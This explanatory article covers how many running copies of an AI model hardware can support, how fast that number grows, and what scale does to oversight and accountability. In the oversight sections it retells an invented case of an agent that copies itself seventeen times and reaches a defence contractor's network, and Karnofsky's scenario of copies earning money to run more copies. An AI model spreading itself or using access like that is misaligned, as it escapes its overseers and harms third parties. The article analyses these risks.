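# Running many copies of an AI system: how fast the number can grow and what this does to oversight and accountability

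## What a running copy is and how one is started

Running many copies of an AI system means using one trained model for many separate tasks at the same time. A developer trains a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on many specialised chips, and the result is a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can use it for one conversation or a great many, but the number of people checking what the system does doesn't grow with the number of conversations. The number of copies therefore affects both oversight and accountability. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and step in. Accountability exists when an identifiable person or organisation has to explain an act and bear its consequences.

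### From a file of weights to a running copy

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the weights. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, and only the text that goes through them changes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes how to distinguish the two terms, counts the weights but not the system prompt as part of the model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two conversations with different system prompts.

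Suppose that a software company sells a bookkeeping assistant to three accounting firms. It has trained no model of its own. It downloads one with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the file, and loads it on a server with eight chips because the file is too large for one. That loaded set of weights is a replica. The company is now the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, and the developer is whoever trained it. (OpenAI and Anthropic are both at once for their own chatbots.)

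A replica does nothing until text arrives. On a weekday morning, 36 employees of the three firms have 40 conversations open, because four of them are using two windows. The server alternates between conversations instead of finishing one before starting the next. It gathers those waiting for a token into a batch, runs the batch through the weights, returns one token to each, and repeats. Even a single chip can process several conversations in parallel, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which part of such a system might count as a mind.

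Each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results, so a figure that one employee types in does not appear in a colleague's conversation. For every token the model reads or writes, each of its attention layers (the parts that let later words draw on earlier ones) computes a "key", which indexes the information at that point in the text, and a "value", which holds the information. The server stores both in the cache. To produce the next token, the model compares a query with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. Each of the 40 conversations is a running copy, meaning a separate stream of work by the model with its own instructions and context.

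Starting another copy is a small operation. Somebody sends the server a new text with instructions at the top. The server opens a cache for that text and adds it to the next batch. Nobody duplicates the model file, so the word "copy" is slightly misleading.

In 39 of the 40 conversations, people ask questions and the model answers. In the last one, an employee wants a year of invoices from ten suppliers checked, and the company has given the model tools to open files, write ledger entries and start further conversations. A running copy that has tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal is called an agent. This agent writes a short brief for each supplier and sends each brief to the server as the start of a new conversation. The ten new running copies are called sub-agents. The server processes them with the same weights and in the same batches as everything else it runs, and they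 report to the agent when they finish. This arrangement is already a commercial product. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI agents, cites the Kimi K2.5 model, whose maker advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

The sub-agents in this example start with a brief and know nothing else about the agent's conversation. The company could have built it differently because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, whoever copies an AI agent has to choose whether to carry over the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. If the entire conversation is carried over, the copies start with identical information and diverge as they receive new inputs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving AI systems identifiers similar to aircraft tail numbers, calls this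 a branch. Its example is a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer, which creates two conversations that share a past and can continue independently. The paper also describes the reverse, a merge, in which software combines two conversations into a new one with access to both histories while the originals continue.

### How many copies are there?

While the sub-agents are at work, the bookkeeping server supports several different answers.

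| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Replicas | 1 |
| Running copies | 50 |
| Agents, sub-agents included | 11 |
| Users | 36 |
| Accounts (one for each firm) | 3 |

All of these counts are correct, and each can change without the others. If the company adds a second server to shorten the waiting time, the number of replicas doubles and the other counts in the table stay the same. If the agent starts another hundred sub-agents, the number of running copies rises from 50 to 150, while the numbers of users and accounts do not change. Chan and colleagues make a related criticism of using accounts for identification, which is that accounts only separate the activities of different users' systems. A deployer that monitored only its three accounts would not know that one of them was running a hundred more agents.

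Writers use the word "instance" for different rows of the table. Beckmann and Butlin use "physical instance" for the hardware that runs the model over some period, which is close to a replica, and "virtual instance" for the model as it takes part in a single conversation, which is a running copy. Chan and colleagues use plain "instance" for a context window together with the user who opened it, roughly a chat session, which is also a running copy. One replica can serve many running copies, so readers of a claim about "ten thousand instances" need to know which sense the writer meant. From here on, "replica" and "running copy" keep the meanings given above, and "instance" appears only where a source's wording matters.

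The running copy is the most useful unit for questions about conduct, because each one has its own instructions and history of actions. Chan and colleagues treat separate sessions as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. They acknowledge that when one chip handles two sessions, a programming error or a computational shortcut might let one session disturb the other. A running copy also has no fixed location. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which a conversation's first message goes to a server in New York, the next to Texas and the third to California. A physical search for the copy that took an action may therefore find only machines that each handled part of the conversation.

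It is harder to count how many *actors* there are. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case from 2030. A householder accepts an offer to speed up a slow internet connection, and the agent that made the offer starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies. Months later federal investigators arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The first agent and its copies could be counted as one actor or as eighteen. The article gives eighteen in one passage and seventeen in another, depending on whether the original is included. In the bookkeeping case, the answer seems to depend on the purpose of the count. The eleven agents are carrying out one employee's request, so someone tracing who asked for the work can treat them as one actor, but someone investigating what happened to the ledger has eleven separate records to read.

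*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) faces the same difficulty with systems that people can clone or fork and that aren't tied to particular hardware. It suggests adding up the computation that all the relevant systems perform instead. This avoids the question of identity, but the total needs interpreting and depends heavily on estimates of how busy the chips are. For the bookkeeping company, the total would show how much computation the server did that morning, but not whether it was for one long task or fifty short ones.

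### What one more copy costs

The developer pays for training once. After that, each further running copy uses chip time, memory and electricity. Beckmann and Butlin give figures for Llama 3 70B, an open-weights model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, from which the memory can be roughly estimated. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. Each token therefore adds about 164,000 numbers to the cache (80 × 8 × 2 × 128), and a conversation of 10,000 tokens adds about 1.6 billion. That is a little over 2 per cent of the number of weights. The replica holds the weights once for all its conversations, so an additional running copy with a conversation of this length needs much less memory than the first.

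Adding a trained person works differently. Each accountant needs years of education, and training one doesn't shorten the training of the next, so a firm that wants ten more has to find ten who are already trained. The bookkeeping agent obtained ten sub-agents by sending ten messages, and each had whatever skill training had put into the weights. The firm can stop all ten and start them again the next day without losing that skill, but it can lose what they learned while running. If a sub-agent works out one supplier's odd numbering system, that knowledge exists only in its own context, and the next day's copy starts without it unless something records it and passes it on.

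Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this cost structure in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) to argue that AI could be dangerous through numbers alone, even if it were no cleverer than people. He assumed that training a system costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more to develop Windows than it costs one person to use it. If that holds for an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, then the computing power that trained the system can afterwards run several hundred million copies, on his assumptions. Those copies could then earn money for more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

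The Windows comparison illustrates the gap between the two costs well, but it fits the second cost less well. A copy of Windows runs on a computer the customer has bought anyway, whereas a running copy of a large model occupies part of an expensive group of chips for as long as it works. Copying the model's file costs almost nothing, but someone has to build or rent the hardware to run it.

Two years later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included the same idea in his definition of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026 and covered by Fortune (2026). Under this definition, a developer can run millions of instances of the model (here, running copies) on the resources used to train it. The instances may work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls the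 result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Both men were describing systems that did not exist when they first wrote, so neither was reporting an actual count. The argument gives an upper limit on the number of copies, because it assumes that the owner uses all of the training chips to run them. The owner may well want those chips for training the next model. The argument also does not by itself establish that there is useful work for so many copies. Amodei writes that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and that extra intelligence likewise helps little where something else, such as the pace of a laboratory experiment, is holding the work back.

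### Oversight and accountability

Suppose one of the ten sub-agents mistakes a credit note for an invoice and enters it in the ledger as a debt. Oversight requires that someone at the accounting firm or the software company can see the entry, recognise it as wrong, and reverse it or stop the agent before it makes more errors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly describe control as the capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. They argue on conceptual grounds, without data, that systems of limited ability can become hard to control at sufficient scale, and they concede that there is no agreed way to measure either capability or control.

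Accountability concerns what happens after the mistake. The employee who asked for the check, the accounting firm, the software company and the model's developer could each have to answer for the false entry. Arbel and colleagues hold that the law must first connect the act to the people best able to control the system. Only then can a court ask whether any of them was at fault, and it may find that none was. Oversight and accountability can exist without each other. A firm may have to pay for an error that nobody could have seen, and a monitoring team may watch an agent do damage without being able to tell who started the agent.

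The number of copies might matter to both oversight and accountability because management, auditing and the courts developed around actors whose numbers grow slowly. An accounting firm that wants a thousand more clerks spends months hiring them and adds supervisors as it does, and each clerk has a name, an address and something to lose. The software company can go from fifty running copies to several thousand by renting more servers for an afternoon. If a person reads and signs every letter the copies draft, letters go out no faster than people can check them. But when the copies act on their own, the same few people have far more to examine in the same time. Accountability is difficult because the copies may be gone before anyone asks about them. In the invented case of the home network, the small models that probed the routers were shut down months before the investigators arrived, and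 nobody says the agent that approved the connection is theirs.

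## How hardware sets the number of copies that can run at once

The bookkeeping company can start another copy by sending text to its server, but each copy takes up memory and slows the others down. A few properties of the chips and the model limit how many copies can run at once, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that number.

### Memory and speed

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits beside the processor so that the processor can read it very quickly. A replica has to fit one set of weights and a key-value cache for each copy into this memory. The limit on copies is therefore:

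copies per replica = (memory − weights − reserve) ÷ cache per copy

Some memory is reserved for temporary results. Each copy's cache grows with every token, so a copy halfway through a long task uses more memory than one that has just started.

Suppose the company's model is Llama 3 70B, running on eight Nvidia H100 chips with each number stored in two bytes. The weights then fill 140 gigabytes, and the cache of a 10,000-token conversation fills about 3.3. An average H100 has 90 gigabytes of memory, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, so eight have 720. If the software reserves 80 gigabytes, the remaining 500 can hold the caches of about 150 copies, each with a conversation of that length.

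The speed at which a chip can read its memory is its bandwidth, and it determines how fast the copies write. To produce one token for every copy in a batch, the chips read all the weights once and each copy's cache once. This gives a second formula:

speed per copy = bandwidth ÷ (weights + copies × cache per copy)

For the eight chips together, the bandwidth is 28.8 terabytes a second.

| Running copies | Data read for each step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
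|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 GB | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 304 GB | 95 | 4,700 |
| 150 | 632 GB | 46 | 6,800 |

Running a single copy is inefficient because the chips read 140 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. With fifty copies, the same read produces fifty tokens. The gain shrinks as the copies' caches together become larger than the weights, and total output cannot exceed about 8,800 tokens a second, which is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of one cache.

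Measurements show the same trade-off. *InferenceX, explained*, a guide to public speed tests from the software vendor Morph, lists a run in which the open-weights model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 216 tokens a second for a single request. In another run, with 64 requests at once, each received 40 tokens a second, so the total output was about twelve times higher. The two runs used different Nvidia chips, so the comparison is rough.

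Processing capacity can run out before memory does. Before the model can answer, the chips must process the user's input, a step called prefill that takes a lot of arithmetic. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weights model with a trillion weights. Kimi compresses the keys and values it stores, so a request with 8,000 tokens of input needs only about 280 megabytes of cache. The rack's memory could hold some 46,000 such caches, but its total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users because the chips are then calculating all the time. With 25,000 tokens of input, output stops rising at 130 users.

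That calculation treats all the input as new, but agents mostly reread what they have already seen. A coding agent keeps its files, instructions and earlier steps in context and adds a little at each turn. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, came from cached prompts. Agents therefore need less prefill for each token they process, but the hardware has to store their long caches. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, observes that a session may launch several short-lived sub-agents with fresh contexts, so its demand for cache comes in bursts, which makes planning harder still.

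Both formulas also assume that the hardware reaches its full stated performance. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated bandwidth, and that each token took a further 5 milliseconds. The uncorrected calculation had overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. If the bookkeeping server matched these fitted figures, its 150 copies would each write about 13 tokens a second instead of 46.

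The H100-equivalent, the usual unit for the size of a company's hardware, is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies, because it compares chips by how much arithmetic they can do. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li of Epoch AI proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in its cache, according to a Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure Nvidia's GB300 is equivalent to eight of the older H200, a much larger lead than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. The index is imprecise, however, and a test with the Kimi K3 model reached only about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated for the GB300.

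### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Whoever runs the chips can decide how to divide them. Dean works out two extreme settings for a company that uses AI agents to do AI research in 2027. The company has a thousand hypothetical chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. The model's 10 trillion weights fill 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Dean reserves another 1.8 terabytes on each chip for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the caches.

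| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per replica | 1 | 10 |
| Replicas | 1,000 | 100 |
| Copies per replica | 440 | 10 |
| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read for each step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Bandwidth per replica | 720 TB/s | 7,200 TB/s |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

In the first setting, each chip holds a whole replica and fills its remaining memory with caches. In the second, ten chips share one replica and read different parts of it at the same time, so each step is much quicker, but together they run only ten copies. Each copy writes thirty times as fast as in the first setting, while the company gets about a fifteenth as much text in total.

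An inspector who knows only how many chips the company has can't tell which setting it uses, so their estimate of the number of copies could be off by a factor of 440. The setting also affects why the copies are hard to supervise. People can't follow 440,000 separate streams of work. A thousand copies produce far fewer streams, but each copy writes roughly a thousand words a second, so one that goes wrong can do a lot more work before anyone has read its first page.

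Dean seems to have assumed throughout that each copy's cache is compressed tenfold, though he doesn't spell this out. His figure of 440 copies per chip depends on it. He gives the average context as 20,000 tokens, the number of layers as 250 and the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside it) as 50,000. If every layer stores a key and a value of that width for each token, one copy's cache contains 500 billion numbers (20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2). At 4 bits each, they take up 250 gigabytes. Eleven terabytes would then hold 44 copies, and the thousand chips would run 44,000. Fitting 440 copies on a chip requires caches of 25 gigabytes, and the 5.3 terabytes in the second setting imply the same size.

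Such compression is realistic. A 25-gigabyte cache in Dean's hypothetical model works out to 1.25 megabytes per token of context. Kimi K2.6, which has a tenth as many weights, needs only about 35 kilobytes per token, according to Epoch AI's figures. The second setting depends much less on compression than the first. With uncompressed caches, the fast copies would still write about 960 tokens a second, because ten caches take up little memory compared with the weights.

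The number of copies also depends on Dean's other assumptions. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, describes coding agents that routinely have more than 100,000 tokens of context. At that length, each of Dean's chips would hold 88 copies, even with the compression. His later projections list the weights at 8 bits instead of 4, which would leave room for about 240 copies at the original context length. He also assumes that the links between the ten chips are fast enough not to slow them down.

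For early 2027, Dean projects a compromise between the two extremes, with 4,000 of these chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The speed formula gives the same speed if four chips share each replica. Without compression, the caches of 300,000 copies would not fit in the chips' memory. For the end of that year, he projects 10,000 chips running 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. He expects the company's best model to have shrunk to 2 trillion weights by then, while becoming far more capable. His summary gives about a million copies for the same date, so the projections are rough.

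### Working back from a training run

Dean could use these formulas because he had invented the chip and the model. For real frontier models, the most advanced ones, developers rarely publish the number of weights or the size of the cache. An older method needs neither. It starts from Karnofsky's observation that the computing power that trained a model is available to run it afterwards, and it works like this:

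copies = (training computation ÷ training time) ÷ (computation per token × tokens per second per copy)

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could run on the hardware used to train it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Spread over 115 days, this is 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. He inferred that GPT-4 had about 500 billion weights, using a rule of thumb about efficient training. A model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token takes about 10¹² FLOP. The training hardware could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

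Davidson also used this method to make a forecast, supposing that each new generation of model would have ten times the weights and ten times the training text. Training such a model takes a hundred times as much computation, because every token of the text passes through every weight, but writing a token takes only ten times as much. If training lasts as long as before, the owner needs a hundred times the hardware, which can then run ten times as many copies. That makes 3 million copies for the next generation and 30 million for the one after. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed instead that better software would keep the computation per token constant, so the same hundredfold increase in hardware would run a hundred times as many copies.

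The result depends heavily on how fast one copy is assumed to work. The method takes this speed from people, so it estimates human equivalents rather than copies. If a person thinks, reads and says a total of ten words a second, which is a generous estimate, one person is equivalent to about 13 tokens a second. At average typing speed, the figure is little more than one token a second. Using typing speed instead raises the count elevenfold with the same chips. A model may also need more tokens than a person to do the same job. If it needs a thousand times as many, the number of human equivalents falls by a factor of a thousand, while the number of copies stays the same.

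The calculation's bigger weakness is that it leaves out memory. Training processes long stretches of text in parallel, which keeps the processors busy. When a model writes one token at a time, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so hardware that achieved 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second in training will probably achieve less when it runs copies. Ignoring this makes the count too high. The calculation also leaves out chips that the company owns but didn't use in the training run. There may be many of these, which would make the count too low.

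### Converting tokens into workers

Epoch AI used a different method in October 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It first estimated, in two ways, how much text GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could produce in a day.

For the hardware calculation, Epoch AI inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. It assumed that the chips would achieve between 5 and 30 per cent of their maximum arithmetic speed, which gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other calculation started from ChatGPT's traffic, which was around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for companies that connect their own software to the model, this comes to 20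 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens in a human working day, again using two methods. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. Eight hours of thought then amount to some 240,000 tokens, and 19 trillion tokens correspond to 80 million workers. The second method allows for the fact that a token of GPT-5's output may not be equivalent to a token of human thought. It uses software tasks that the research organisation METR has given to AI systems and also timed people on. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens correspond to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent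 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Most of that range comes from the assumed number of tokens in a working day. If daily output stays at 19 trillion tokens, raising that number from 240,000 to 8 million lowers the estimate from 80 million workers to 2.4 million, a factor of 33. The hardware calculation's range for daily output covers only a factor of ten. Better information about OpenAI's chips would therefore narrow the estimate less than knowing how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. That number varies by task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use if human thought were counted in tokens this way.

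The 7 million is a number of equivalent workers, not of running copies. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, which would keep 5 million copies writing continuously at 45 tokens a second. The two numbers happen to be close, but if GPT-5 needed half as many tokens for each task, the same 5 million copies would count as twice as many workers.

Epoch AI compared its result with an older approach that divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. This gives OpenAI about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI described that figure as 500 times smaller than its own, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. Even a 70-fold gap shows that the estimate depends heavily on how a worker is defined.

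### From memory chips to agents

A year later, Epoch AI published a hardware-based estimate for the whole world. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory production limits the production of AI chips. It calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips this memory could supply and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The article summarises a longer report by Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, whose entry on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models.

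Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. That is eleven times the 171 million at the top of the frontier range, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the organisation's newsletter, calls the 1.9 billion figure the upper bound.

Li and Bye then convert agents into full-time workers. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. The frontier range becomes roughly 140 to 700 million workers, and the 1.9 billion agents become 8 billion. For comparison, they estimate that the United States has 100 million knowledge workers.

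This conversion measures hours of work, but not the ability or speed of the agents. An agent that spends all night on a repair that can't work adds as many hours as one that spends the night finishing a useful program. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. Adding agents may also fail to make up for what each one lacks. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a sceptical essay of October 2026, argues from experiments with groups of agents that running more of them in parallel solves many problems sooner but adds little on harder ones. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. The hours still matter for oversight when the work is poor, because an agent that makes no progress can still delete files or send messages that somebody has to check.

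### A ceiling and a population

The four methods give numbers from a thousand to nearly two billion, and they are counting different things.

| Method | Starting point | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run (Davidson) | Hardware that trained GPT-4 | Copies writing 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Dean | 1,000 hypothetical chips | Running copies, at a speed the owner chooses | 1,000 to 440,000 |
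| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's traffic | Human working days' worth of tokens | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye | Memory shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | Agents running without a break | 33 to 171 million; 1.9 billion with a cheaper model |

Three of the four estimates give a hardware ceiling, the number of copies that could run if the chips did nothing else. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is only partly a ceiling, because one of its two figures for daily output came from the chips and the other from the messages people were sending. None of the four is a count of copies observed running. The number actually running is smaller than the ceiling for several reasons.

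Training takes up many of a developer's chips. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 40 per cent of its computing power for training runs and 33 per cent for customers. Another 20 per cent went to producing synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. Producing this text means running the model, so some of the copies a company runs are for development, and customers never see them. Models that monitor other models also use chips. A single developer has only part of the world's AI hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

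Chips in service rarely run at full capacity, because a deployer has to keep enough of them for the busiest hour and requests don't arrive at times that make them easy to batch. Dean assumes that OpenAI's chips achieve 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when serving customers. Low figures like this reflect time spent waiting for memory as well as for users, so they don't mean that nine in ten chips are idle.

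There also has to be enough paid work. Li and Bye suppose that only a fifth of the computing power in their forecast serves paying customers. At current prices, that fifth would have to earn between 2.6 and 5.3 trillion dollars a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach about 1 trillion dollars by the end of 2027, enough to pay for between a fifth and two-fifths of that capacity. Current prices are a doubtful basis for this estimate, though, because according to Epoch AI the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter. Lower prices might attract enough new work to keep the chips busy, or they might just reduce revenue. In an article of May 2026, Epoch AI warned instead of a shortage of computing power, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing faster than supply. If that continues, the chips will be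 busy, but long contexts and large models will keep the number of copies well below what the most economical setting allows.

Cost also affects how an owner divides the hardware. At Dean's assumed price of $600,000 per chip, the thousand chips in his example cost $600 million. That comes to about $1,400 per copy if they run 440,000 slow copies, or $600,000 per copy if they run a thousand fast ones. A company with hundreds of thousands of separate customer requests would choose the slow copies. If it instead had one long problem, in which each step depends on the last, it might choose fewer, faster copies.

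## How fast the number grows and what slows it

A deployer can start more copies on installed chips within seconds, while adding chips takes months. The deployer can also replace the model that every copy runs without changing the number of copies. A growth rate for "the number of copies" can therefore mean several things.

### Starting copies, adding chips and swapping models

Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 needs about a millisecond of arithmetic to read an 8,000-token brief. At 65 per cent of its stated speed, the rack could start 870 copies, its most productive load, in under two seconds. Adding a replica takes longer because a server has to load the weights first. If the bookkeeping company's second server reads the 140-gigabyte file from a disk at 2 gigabytes a second, it will be ready in 70 seconds.

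The chips' memory eventually fills up. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, explains that the server must then discard some caches and recompute them later, which adds delay and cost. Since March 2025, Nvidia has offered software called Dynamo that instead moves rarely used caches to ordinary memory or disks. The cache of an agent waiting for a supplier's reply can stay on disk overnight, and the agent can resume in the morning. A deployer may therefore have many more copies partway through a task than its chips can run at once, and an overseer who counts only the active ones will miss the rest.

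New chips have to be bought, delivered and installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from its hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By late 2025 this took only weeks. Because of this delay, sales figures overstate how many chips are running. Manufacturers had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of those, 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

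Replacing the model can change how every copy behaves at once. Suppose the bookkeeping company replaces Llama 3 70B with a newer model one evening. The next morning the same 36 employees open the same 40 conversations, but every copy may follow instructions differently and make different mistakes. Long tasks can continue from their saved text, although the server has to compute new caches because the old ones came from the old weights. Leading developers release new versions often. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares Fable 5.1 with its rivals in mid-September, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test of Fable 5.2 on office work in mid-November. Growth rates for chips or copies don't measure these changes, yet an overseer may have to repeat every test done on the previous version.

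### Growth in hardware

Emberson fitted a trend to the computing power that chip makers sold each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents, and found that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). At that rate it doubles every seven months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3). *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the annual growth factor, or a doubling every six to eight months.

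The rate has since fallen. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they grew roughly sixfold. The longer trend includes that surge, so growth over the next few years will probably be slower than the trend. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

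Capacity for running agents has grown faster than arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity for agent work, on the inference index described earlier, grew 4.6-fold. The gap comes mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, they provide about 73 per cent of the agent capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic speed.

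The same article gives a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1 times, but this covers only uncertainty about which chips were sold and in what numbers, not errors in the index. In the check with Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput. If every type of chip falls short by half, the growth rate stays the same, because both years' totals shrink equally. If only the newest chips do, growth was slower. The B300 and GB300 account for 47 per cent of the 2026 total, so halving their contribution lowers growth from 4.6 to about 3.5 times, assuming that hardly any had been sold a year earlier.

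Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The step from the H200 to the GB300 brought an eightfold increase, but Epoch AI's model gives only about a 2.2-fold increase for the step to the Rubin generation.

A single company's stock of chips can grow faster than the world total. OpenAI has disclosed year-end figures for the electrical power of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them into numbers of chips.

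| End of year | Power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |

This is a 17-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every six months. Power accounts for a factor of 9.5, and more efficient chips for the remaining 1.8. The conversion depends on assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented, but an estimate based on its reported cloud spending of $16 billion in 2025 gives a broadly similar result. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to run models for customers in 2025, and a smaller share in 2024, so its computing power for customers grew faster than the total.

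The main hardware trends, with their doubling times, are:

| What grew | Period | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter | since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Computing power sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, all chips sold | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 8.7 months |
| Modelled agent capacity, all chips sold | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |
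| OpenAI's fleet | 2023 to 2025 | 4.1 | 6 months |

### Why cheaper models don't simply multiply the count

Models also become cheaper to run. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found in *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, September 2026) that the cost of a given performance fell 47 per cent a quarter on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, with data since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs a dollar today costs 53 cents in three months and about 8 cents in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), or roughly 13 times less each year.

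Multiplying the 13-fold yearly fall in cost by the growth in spending gives an estimate of how fast the number of copies grows. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year, so the estimate is 22-fold a year. This is more consistent than multiplying by the 3.3-fold growth in hardware, which would give 43-fold but count hardware improvements twice. AI chips deliver about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, and the fall in cost already includes that gain.

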